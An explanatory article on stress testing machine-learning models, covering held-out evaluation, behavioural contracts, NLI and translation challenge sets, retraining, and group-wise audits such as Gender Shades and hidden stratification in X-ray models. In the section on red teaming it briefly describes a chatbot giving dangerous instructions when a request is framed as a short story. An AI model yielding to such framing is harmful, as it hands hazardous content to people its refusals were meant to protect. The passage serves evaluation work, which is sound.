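# Stress testing machine-learning models to find systematic failures

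## What a test score guarantees and what a stress test adds

A stress test evaluates a machine-learning model on inputs chosen or altered so that the results can show a stated expectation about the model's behaviour to be false. Researchers have run stress tests on image classifiers, medical risk models and language-processing systems, often after the models had scored well on an ordinary test. An ordinary test measures average performance on one source of data, so a model can score well and still behave badly in many cases.

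### Held-out evaluation

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, which are set during training. In supervised learning, the most common type, a training program receives examples that pair an input with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it, or a patient's record with the eventual diagnosis. The program changes the numbers until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. A large enough model can memorise its training examples, so success on them proves little, and developers keep some examples out of training. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) describe the usual division: developers use training data to train the model, validation data to tune the learning algorithm, and test data to check the result.

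Held-out evaluation means scoring the model on unseen examples that come at random from the same source as the training data. Papers also call it i.i.d. evaluation, for "independent and identically distributed". What it estimates has an exact definition. Write P for the source, f for the model, and ℓ for a penalty that compares the model's answer f(X) with the correct answer Y. In the simplest case the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error is then

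R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for pairs (X, Y) from P,

which is the average penalty over everything the source could produce. Nobody can compute that directly, but the average penalty over a random test set approximates it, and the approximation improves at a known rate as the set grows. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test items right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Its accuracy on further data from the same source very probably lies between 93.6% and 96.4%.

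*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a held-out score as a guarantee about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Calculating the score requires no theory of how the model works, so the guarantee holds even for a model that nobody understands.

The guarantee no longer holds if the test data have influenced the model. A post on Google's blog Policy by the Numbers explains how this happens in competitions with a public leaderboard. Once a team changes its model in response to an earlier held-out score, the model and the test data are no longer independent. The public score can then keep rising while true performance stays the same. The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used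 on. Some shift seems to be normal, since Zhang and colleagues observe that test data usually do not fully represent future data.

Even if the test data are clean and the source never changes, the guarantee covers only an average in which every item counts the same. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. These evaluations typically used held-out data, but few papers broke their scores down by group, and most gave no error bars.

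### One average, two patterns of error

Suppose the model with 950 right answers out of 1,000 reads chest X-rays, and 40 of the 1,000 images come from a portable scanner. The table compares two of the many ways the 50 errors could be distributed across the images.

| | Images | Errors, clustered | Errors, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 40 | 20 (50%) | 2 (5%) |
| All other images | 960 | 30 (3.1%) | 48 (5%) |
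| Whole test set | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

In the clustered case, the model fails on half of the portable images and about 3% of the rest. The error rate on the whole test set hides this difference because portable images make up only 4% of the set (0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 3.1% ≈ 5%). Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If 50 errors fell at random among 1,000 images, a group of 40 chosen beforehand would contain about two on average, and the probability of 20 or more would be well under one in a trillion. With only 40 images, the true error rate on portable scans could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 65%, but that whole range is far above 3%.

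At a hospital where 40% of the images come from portable scanners, the scattered model would still score 95%, but the clustered model would drop to about 78%, assuming the error rates within each group stay the same. The hospital could not have predicted this difference from the models' held-out scores, which were identical.

Errors that recur on a describable kind of input make up a systematic failure. The contrast is with random failure, which the IEEE (1990), the engineers' professional body, defined in its software glossary as failure that is unpredictable except in a probabilistic or statistical sense. The word "describable" does real work here. Anyone can gather all 50 errors into a group after the fact and report that the model fails on 100% of it, so the description has to pick out its members without mentioning whether the model got them right. It also matters how many descriptions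 the analyst tried. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans for a link with acne, one colour after another, until some colour passes the usual threshold of significance by luck. An analyst who slices a test set in enough ways will find a bad-looking slice by the same route, and needs fresh examples from that slice to confirm it. (A slice is a subset of test examples that share a describable property.)

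A model's real errors are often a mixture of some with a clear pattern and some without. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted 100 mistakes made by a leading model of the time, long since superseded, that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They traced 29% of the mistakes to the number of words the two sentences shared and 13% to negation words such as "no" and "not". They could find no source for another 26%, which may have been random or may have had a pattern that nobody thought of.

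Systematic failures do harm when nobody has found the pattern. When users know the pattern, a model that fails systematically can be more useful than one that fails at random. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes two models that each score 50% on a yes-or-no task. One guesses at random, while the other is right more often for some groups of people than for others, and its user knows which groups. The user therefore has reason to rely on the second model in some cases, but never on the first. In the X-ray example, a hospital that knows about the portable scanner can send those images to a radiologist and let the model read the rest, on which it scores 97%.

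### Stating the expectation as a contract

To look for such a pattern, a tester has to say what the model ought to do. Jacovi and colleagues supply a vocabulary for this, taken from philosophical work on trust between people. They define trusting a model as believing that it will uphold a particular contract, which they insist on making explicit. "The model does not discriminate by race" counts as a contract, although a loose one, but "the model is good" does not. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can uphold it, regardless of what anyone believes. The contract also has to specify the context, since a medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training set and badly on patients with rarer features.

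D'Amour and colleagues turned this into a definition of testing. They define a contract as an explicit statement of expected behaviour, and a stress test as an evaluation on inputs specifically designed so that they can falsify it. Held-out evaluation checks one contract among many, which concerns average performance on more of the same data. For the X-ray model, a developer might write a contract that the error rate on portable scans is at most twice the error rate on other scans. The scattered model satisfies this contract, but the clustered model breaks it because its error rate on portable scans is 16 times its rate on other scans.

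A clear violation shows that a model does not satisfy a contract, while a pass only makes it more credible that the model does, because the designed inputs are a sample of the cases the contract covers. *Trust in AI* (2022) expresses this credibility as a score for the subjective likelihood that a model will satisfy a contract, given the evidence the user has collected about its behaviour.

Even a violation is only evidence against the model if the test was valid. Jacovi and colleagues list what a tester assumes, namely that the labels are correct and the examples representative for this contract, that the world has not changed much since the data was collected, and that the metric really expresses the contract. The last assumption is the hardest to ensure. A developer who wants to test a contract about race could compare error rates between groups, compare how often each group receives a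 favourable decision, or check whether similar individuals receive similar treatment. Each measure captures a different part of fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them. So a stress test can show that a model violates the contract as the tester formalised it, but critics can still dispute whether that formal version matches the contract in ordinary words.

### Where the term comes from

Software engineers had used the term "stress testing" for decades. The IEEE glossary defines it as evaluating a system "at or beyond the limits of its specified requirements". A later vocabulary from three standards bodies, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), narrows it to testing performance under more load than anyone specified or anticipated, or with less memory or other resources than the system's stated minimum. It defines load testing separately, as testing within anticipated conditions of low, typical and peak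 usage. A ticketing website that must serve 10,000 buyers at once would undergo a load test at 10,000 and a stress test at 50,000.

Naik and colleagues cite this tradition and describe stress testing as testing "beyond normal operational capacity" to find weaknesses and confirm that a system meets its specification. One of their own tests adds the words "and true is true" to the end of a sentence. The addition is logically empty, so the correct answer stays the same, and the computer does almost the same work as before. Stress testing in machine learning thus has the same aim but doesn't require overloading the system. The inputs can be routine, such as an X-ray from a portable scanner, but a random sample from the training source would contain too few of them, or none, to show whether the model handles them correctly.

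Bank stress tests are a looser analogy. For the 2026 round, the US Federal Reserve took financial data from 32 banks and used its own supervisory models to project each bank's losses and capital in a hypothetical severe global recession (Federal Reserve, 2026). Its June 2026 results projected total losses of more than $708 billion and a fall in aggregate capital of 1.6 percentage points, which left it above the required minimum. These figures are calculations of what would happen, so their accuracy depends on the supervisory models. A tester of a machine-learning model can run the model itself on difficult inputs and compare its answers with the correct ones. This is a considerable advantage, but it extends only to the inputs the tester thought to prepare.

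### Benchmarks, attacks and red teaming

Three other practices overlap with stress testing, and the borders are not sharp.

A benchmark is a shared data set and metric for ranking models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the method to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking models on the test part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that benchmarking has become the dominant way to evaluate models and that old benchmarks lose their usefulness as scores rise, with methods now reaching about 99.87% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once used to test new methods. A benchmark can show which model scores higher even if no one has stated what a model must be able to do. ImageNet-C, which adds noise and other corruptions to photographs from the standard image collection ImageNet, can serve as a stress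 test or a benchmark. D'Amour and colleagues count it among stress tests because it checks whether a classifier's answers survive a change that should not matter. Researchers also use it as a benchmark to rank models for robustness. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the claim that the score supports.

An adversarial attack searches for an input that makes one particular model fail, often using the model's internal numbers to guide the search, and a single such input is enough for it to succeed. A stress test measures how often models fail on a kind of input chosen because it matters for some stated reason. A calculation by D'Amour and colleagues falls between the two. They analysed a simple neural network whose first layer is random and fixed. Two copies with different random layers reach indistinguishable held-out error. The researchers then worked out a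 small constant shift, tailored to one copy, to add to every test input. The shift roughly tripled that copy's error and hardly changed the other's. Tailoring the shift to one model is an attacker's technique, but the result refutes the general expectation that models with equal held-out error are interchangeable, so it seems fair to call the calculation a stress test.

In red teaming, people or other models act as adversaries and try to make a system behave badly. They improvise, follow up what works, and collect incidents, which prove that a failure is possible but give little idea of how common it is. Suppose a red-teamer finds that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when the request is part of a short story. A colleague could turn this discovery into a stress test by writing 200 such requests, each in a plain and a fictional version, and comparing how many of each the chatbot refuses.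 The exact boundary between red teaming and stress testing is hard to draw, and probably not important.

### The basic forms

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three ways to build a stress test. A tester can split an existing test set into groups and score the model on each one, as with the portable scanner. A tester can also score the model on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as noisier images or images from another instrument. Finally, a tester can alter individual examples in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, and score the model on each original together with its altered versions.

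## Tests built from a suspected weakness

All three constructions depend on some idea of where the model might fail. The oldest approach is to suspect one weakness and write test items that a system with that weakness will get wrong. Language researchers did this well before anyone called it stress testing. Their work also shows that a tester who correctly identifies a failure can easily misjudge its cause.

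### Hand-written items

In the mid-1990s the FraCaS consortium, a European group of linguists and computer scientists, looked for a fair way to compare how well language-processing systems handle meaning. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) chose to test inference. The tester gives a system a short text and a claim, and the system must decide whether the claim follows from the text. Both are written in ordinary sentences, so the test favours no particular theory of how a machine should represent meaning.

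Each group of items covers one feature of language. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not imply that no delegate finished the report, since a delegate may have finished it late. A system that drops "on time" from every sentence will get the survey item right and the report item wrong. Cooper and colleagues wanted many claims that do not follow, because a set of only valid inferences would invite "conscious and unconscious cheating".

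MacCartney later converted the collection to a machine-readable form, described in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, and counted 346 problems. Of these, 80 cover quantifiers such as "every" and "few", 75 cover expressions of time, and only 8 cover verbs. The correct answer is "yes" for 52%, so a system that always answered "yes" would get about half right. The consortium tested no system. Building an inference component was beyond the project's scope, and hardly any software of the time did much with meaning. *COLE* (2025), a French benchmark for language models, still includes FraCaS.

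In machine translation, a test set built from a suspected weakness is usually called a challenge set. *ACES* (2022) traces the practice to King and Falkedal (1990). In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences whose French translations need a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped. With two exceptions, they used words that occurred at least 100 times in their training data, so that a failure would suggest a problem with structure rather than rare vocabulary. Three French speakers answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored other mistakes.

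Two systems of an older type, which piece together translations of short phrases, succeeded on 31% and 32% of the judgments. A neural network scored 53%, and Google's production system of December 2016 scored 68%. These differences did not match those in BLEU, the standard automatic measure, which compares a translation's wording with that of a human translation. The two older systems were 2.3 BLEU points apart, although they did about equally well on the challenge set. The neural network was only 0.4 BLEU points above the better of them, although it led by 21 percentage points on the challenge set.

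These systems are long obsolete. Most of the 26 categories contained only three to six sentences, so a category score of 0% can mean just three failures, though every system failed all three sentences with "miss". Isabelle and colleagues described their sentences as a way to "stress-test" translation systems, but they kept ordinary test sets for predicting performance on new text, which a collection of deliberately hard sentences cannot do.

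### Distracting sentences

Writing every test item by hand requires an expert and limits the size of the test. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a program to do most of the writing. They studied SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. They suspected that models picked a sentence that shared many words with the question and took an answer of the right type from it, even if the sentence didn't answer the question.

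Their program therefore wrote a sentence that resembles the question but answers a different one. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then chose a false answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid online workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The program added one of the remaining sentences to the end of the paragraph without changing the correct answer.

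Sixteen published models averaged an F1 score of 75.4 on the original questions and 36.4 with the added sentence. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. Part of the drop occurred because the program tried up to five versions of each sentence and kept the one that lowered the score of the model being tested the most. With one version chosen at random, the models averaged 46.6. People scored 92.6 on the original questions and 89.2 with the random version.

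The models' wrong answers are stronger evidence that they match words than the drop in their scores is. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely answered wrongly, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in only 27.3% of their errors, which suggests that many of those errors were ordinary slips. The models also coped better with short questions. Changing one word of a short question makes it much less similar to the added sentence, so the sentence is less likely to mislead a model that matches words.

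### Stress tests for natural language inference

Naik and colleagues introduced the term "stress test" to natural language inference, the modern form of the FraCaS task. The model labels a pair of sentences "entailment" if the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. They took their ordinary examples from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs made by giving online workers a premise and having them write a hypothesis to fit each label.

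The researchers based the tests on the 100 mistakes they had sorted by cause. Besides shared words and negation, they found smaller groups: 12% of the mistakes called for knowledge of the world, 6% had no clear answer even for people, 5% involved antonyms, 4% numbers, 3% a premise much longer than the hypothesis, and 3% bad grammar or spelling. They left out world knowledge, which is hard to test automatically, and the ambiguous cases. For the rest, they wrote programs that generate thousands of examples. The table gives the accuracy of the model whose mistakes they had sorted, compared with about 33% for guessing.

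| Test | What the program does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | Nothing | 74.2% |
| Antonyms | Replaces a word with its opposite | 15.1% |
| Numbers | Changes or qualifies a quantity | 21.2% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| Length | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2% |
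| Spelling | Misspells one word of the hypothesis | 51.1% |

The antonym and number tests are competence tests, which check whether a model can do a kind of reasoning that the task requires. For the antonym test, the program pairs a sentence such as "I love the Cinderella story" with a copy that says "hate", and labels the pair a contradiction. Swapping in an antonym does not always produce a contradiction, so three annotators checked 100 pairs, and at least two agreed with the label for 86% of them. The number test takes its sentences from algebra problems. For example, the statement that Tim has 350 pounds of cement entails that he has less than 750 pounds. If the two statements are swapped, the pair is neutral, because less than 750 pounds could be any smaller amount. The annotators confirmed 91% of the labels in the number test and judged 98% of the examples trivial for a person.

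Word overlap, negation and length are distraction tests. They add a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation, and a short proof shows that this cannot change the correct label. Call the premise p, the hypothesis h and the tautology t. Since t is always true, "h and t" is true in exactly the situations in which h is true. It follows that

- p entails "h and t" exactly when p entails h;
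- p contradicts "h and t" exactly when p contradicts h.

A neutral pair is one where neither entailment nor contradiction holds, so it stays neutral. Adding a tautology t to the premise p also preserves the label, because "p and t" is true in exactly the same situations as p. A program can therefore add a tautology to every pair in MultiNLI and keep the old labels.

The proof shows that the addition doesn't logically change the correct label, but it might still confuse people, because they expect a sentence to have a point. Naik and colleagues had annotators relabel the altered pairs. The annotators agreed with the original label for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, similar to the usual agreement on MultiNLI. The paper gives no such figure for the negation test.

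The remaining test adds noise by either swapping two neighbouring letters in a word or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The model in the table lost 23 points on this test, while another leading model, which represents each word partly by its letters, lost about 5.

All six models in the study did worse on every test than on ordinary pairs. The two competence scores in the table are below chance, so this model was following some rule that gives wrong answers on these items, not guessing. In the antonym test, the two sentences differ by a single word, and 80% of the model's errors were "entailment", as expected if a model takes a large share of common words as a sign of entailment. The models also seem to have learned particular opposites more than the general idea of an opposite. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model handled correctly, 90% had appeared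 in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that both got wrong.

### What the negation test measured

The negation test was based on a suspicion that "no" and "not" push a model towards "contradiction". If so, adding "and false is not true" should make the model label more entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions. Naik and colleagues compared the errors with those on ordinary pairs and found that the leading models gave more wrong "neutral" answers, but not more wrong "contradiction" answers. They suggested that the added words reduced the proportion of words the two sentences shared, and that the models associated low overlap with neutrality.

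The phrase "and true is true" contains no negation, yet it lowered the score of the model in the table by 27 points, compared with 35 for "and false is not true". For the other three leading models, the drop caused by the phrase without "not" was between 72% and 86% as large as the drop caused by the phrase with it. A developer who took 39.5% as a measure of trouble with negation, and collected more training sentences containing "not", would mostly have been treating the wrong cause.

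Low overlap is not the whole explanation either. In the word-overlap test, wrong "neutral" answers made up 85% of one leading model's errors but only 43% of the errors of the model in the table. The test also covers only half of the original suspicion, which was that high overlap leads to "entailment" and low overlap to "neutral". Adding words to the hypothesis can only lower the overlap. (McCoy and colleagues later built a test called HANS for the high-overlap half.)

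A fall in accuracy shows that the change affects the model. To learn which property of the change is responsible, a tester has to look at the wrong answers and try a similar change without the suspected property.

### Retraining and inoculation

An obvious remedy is to train the model on examples like those in the test. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to a copy of every training pair, then retrained two models on the originals and copies. A simple baseline network improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test, close to its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. With a new phrase, "green is not red", the retrained network scored 49.0%. They did not report its earlier score on that phrase, but 49.0% is close to the 51.4% it had scored on the first phrase before retraining. The network had apparently learned to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant additions in general. The model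 in the table gained less on the negation test, rising from 39.5% to 49.3%, and its score on ordinary pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%.

Jia and Liang trained a model on paragraphs with a distracting sentence added at the end, which raised its score on such paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different false answers, the same trained model scored 39.2. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

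Retraining can also help diagnose a failure. A model may fail because its training data contained too few inputs of the relevant kind, or because it cannot learn to handle them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tried to distinguish these causes by training a model further on at most 1,000 examples from the stress test. They scored the retrained model on fresh examples of both the stress test and the ordinary data. They applied the method to two models on five of the inference tests, and to two other models on the distracting sentences.

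| Result after the dose | Interpretation | Tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test score recovers and ordinary score holds | The training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a weakness | Spelling, length |
| Ordinary score falls | The test and the ordinary data conflict | Numbers, distracting sentences |

On word overlap and negation, one model closed more than 90% of the gap between its stress-test and ordinary scores with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set.

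The most surprising result came from the number test, where the same model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, surprisingly few for learning arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules solve 82% of the test without reading any numbers. The rules give "contradiction" if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and otherwise "neutral" or "entailment", depending on which sentence contains the phrase. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about quantities, though a low score still means that it gets easy questions wrong. Liu and colleagues did not draw conclusions from the antonym test, because every answer there is "contradiction" and a model can pass by learning to always give that answer.

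The method's evidence about word overlap and negation is open to dispute, because Liu and colleagues scored the treated models on the same phrases they had used for the treatment. The recovery shows that a model can learn to ignore the phrases used in its treatment, but the "green is not red" result suggests that such a recovery may not extend to others. Showing that varied training data would cure the general weakness would require a test with phrases that were not in the dose. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses a similar concern in reading comprehension, that the dose may fit a model to the quirks of the stress test.

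Training on altered examples can also hurt a model's performance. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 altered examples to train a model that judges statements about tables. The model's scores improved on the altered tests but fell on the original ones.

### Later models on the same tests

The models in these experiments came before transformers were widely used in language processing. A transformer is a neural network that relates each word of a text to all the others, and developers usually train it on a very large body of general text before any specific task. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) applied the same inference tests to three early transformers, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. The models scored 86% to 90% on ordinary pairs, 84% to 88% on the length tests and 80%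 to 85% on the spelling tests, so the length and spelling weaknesses had largely gone. Scores improved to between 64% and 75% on antonyms and between 57% and 65% on numbers, but the number scores were still lower than the three rules achieve without reading a number. Scores remained at 61% to 71% on word overlap and 57% to 60% on negation.

This pattern fits the inoculation results fairly well. Performance on the spelling and length tests, where the models had seemed to be at fault, improved most when the models changed. Word overlap and negation, where the fault had seemed to lie in MultiNLI, remained a problem for new models that had also learned the task from MultiNLI. The comparison is loose because transformers had both a new design and a great deal of new training text.

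Models with similar scores also made opposite mistakes. On the negation test, Aspillaga and colleagues found that over 90% of BERT's and XLNet's errors were entailed pairs labelled neutral, whereas 85% of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labelled entailed. They also repeated "and true is true" up to five times in the hypothesis. One copy reduced XLNet's accuracy by about 20%, but further copies brought it almost back to its ordinary level. If low word overlap caused the errors, each extra copy should have reduced accuracy further, so that explanation does not apply to XLNet.

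By 2023 the best models did much better. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues trained 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) for specific tasks. The best scores on the inference tests were 76.8% for negation, 83.1% for word overlap and 89.1% for antonyms. With distracting sentences, the best F1 score was 84.1, about 10 points below the same model's ordinary score. But *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that making models larger hardly helped them with inferences that depend on negation if they had not been trained for the task.

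Scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on these exact tests are hard to find. These models very probably handle "and true is true", but the published evidence comes from related tests and mostly from models that have since been replaced. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) altered texts that models had to classify as positive or negative, using categories much like those of CheckList, a scheme for organising many small tests. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the altered inputs, depending on the category, and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74% to 90%. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a language model that correctly noted that a premise and a hypothesis were identical and then answered "neutral", but this single case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

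*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses tautologies as one of its distractions, placing sentences such as "True is not false" before logic problems.

Errors in a test's labels limit how well it can measure a strong model. The 89.1% score on antonyms is higher than the 86% of labels that annotators confirmed. They checked only 100 pairs, so the true share of good labels could be several points higher, but a model that scored 100% would almost certainly be matching some labels that people reject.

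A model can also score well on a stress test because of cues in the original pairs that the test alters. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models on 368 newly written inference items that none of them could have seen in training. When words were missing or changed, all eight kept more of their performance on items in the style of MultiNLI than on items without its cues. Most of the 2018 stress tests consist of altered MultiNLI pairs, so part of a good score on them could come from these cues, which reflect the habits of the people who wrote the pairs.

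## Comparing groups and changing conditions

Even without a theory of the rule a model follows, a tester can often work from a suspicion that the model does worse on some inputs than on others, or that it will do worse in a new place. Two of the types of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe check such suspicions by comparing average scores. A stratified test splits a standard test set by a feature A, such as the type of scanner, and compares the scores on the slices. A shifted test uses examples from a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in a specific way.

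A short formula connects them. Write Rₐ(f) for the expected error of model f within the slice where A = a. The expected error on the whole source is then a weighted average,

R(f) = Σₐ P(A = a) × Rₐ(f),

and a stratified test estimates the error in each slice. Suppose that only the mix of slices changes, as when a hospital buys more portable scanners. The tester can put the new proportions into the formula and calculate the new average, which cannot be worse than the error in the worst slice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, call this subpopulation shift. They distinguish it from domain generalization, where the new data come from a hospital or camera that contributed nothing to training. Such a slice has weight zero in the formula, so the held-out score does not measure it at all, and the tester has to collect new data.

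### Error rates by group

The best-known stratified test is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in spring 2017. Existing collections of faces were poorly suited to this test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 22 of the 500 people were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three points as darker. The table shows the share of each group that the software got wrong.

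| Product (2017) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, which a comparison by skin tone alone would not have shown. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people tested but at least 61% of each product's errors. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, yet it was more accurate on darker men than on lighter women.

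The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men. However, its figures fit only the plainer reading used in the table. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men, so every face it labelled female was a woman's. Its error rate for women would therefore be zero under the paper's definition, but the paper reports 23.8% for darker women in that group.

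The European portraits tended to be sharper and less varied in pose than the African ones, so picture quality could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the 437 South Africans alone, whose portraits had good resolution and consistent lighting. Darker-skinned women again had by far the highest error rates, from 23.8% to 36.0%. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but skin colour itself may not be the cause. The researchers point out that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

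All three companies released new versions of these products within seven months of the audit, and by August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women on the same portraits had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. IBM's error rates for its best and worst groups still differed by about 17 points, and Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

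Most current testing of this kind concerns a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that such systems now err about once in 1,000 attempts under good conditions, but still tend to make more errors on women and on Black people. NIST, the US standards institute, runs an ongoing stratified test, which it describes in *FRTE Demographics*. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to wrongly match about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then compares that rate across sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth. It scores missed matches separately because they depend strongly on picture quality, whereas wrong matches vary between groups even when the pictures are good.

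### Groups that nobody recorded

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare, but in medical imaging the group that matters may have no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and clinically distinct conditions. A model can fail on one of them while its score for the whole label stays high. The researchers call the presence of such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification.

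Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the chest and the lung collapses. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set as with or without a drain, so that this impression could be checked with a stratified test.

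The researchers scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the model did worse on the patients it was most important to find. This difference was hard to see in the overall AUC because 80% of the cases had drains. If both groups were compared with the same negative cases, the overall AUC would be their weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The reported 0.87 is lower, so the three figures probably were not calculated from exactly the same scans.

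For hip fractures, the radiologist instead listed the subtypes before looking at any errors. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 classed as cervical (in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 classed as subtle. A list made in advance covers only the subtypes its author thinks of, and someone reading through errors may overlook a rare but dangerous group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a program to look for the groups, with mixed success.

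Error rates sometimes differ widely between the patient groups that hospitals record, and sometimes hardly at all. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) compared how often models missed retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The rates differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by 3 points between the sexes. On skin images, the gaps by age and sex were below 2 points.

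*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) notes that results on subsets matter for approval by the US drug regulator, and that testers need records identifying those subsets. However, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that dividing data by recorded categories misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains.

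### How large a slice has to be

Even a well-labelled slice may be too small to support a conclusion. In the earlier X-ray example, where the model misread half of 40 portable scans, the 95% margin of error was about 15 percentage points either way. For a model that gets a proportion p of n items right, the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of test items, so cutting it from 15 points to 5 requires about 385 items. If portable scans make up 4% of a hospital's images, a random test set would need about 9,600 images to include 385 portable scans.

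Comparing two slices is even harder than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose a model scores 50% on one 40-item slice and 70% on another. The margin of error on the difference is about 21 points, so the 20-point gap could be due to chance.

For example, a sensitivity of 90% on the 38 subtle hip fractures means that the model missed about four of them. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%, which is still below the 98.1% for all fractures, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. A perfect score on a small slice can also mislead. *Gender Shades* reports no errors on lighter-skinned South African women for any of the three products, but there were only about 27 such women. A product with a true error rate of 10% on this group would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors on 27 women.

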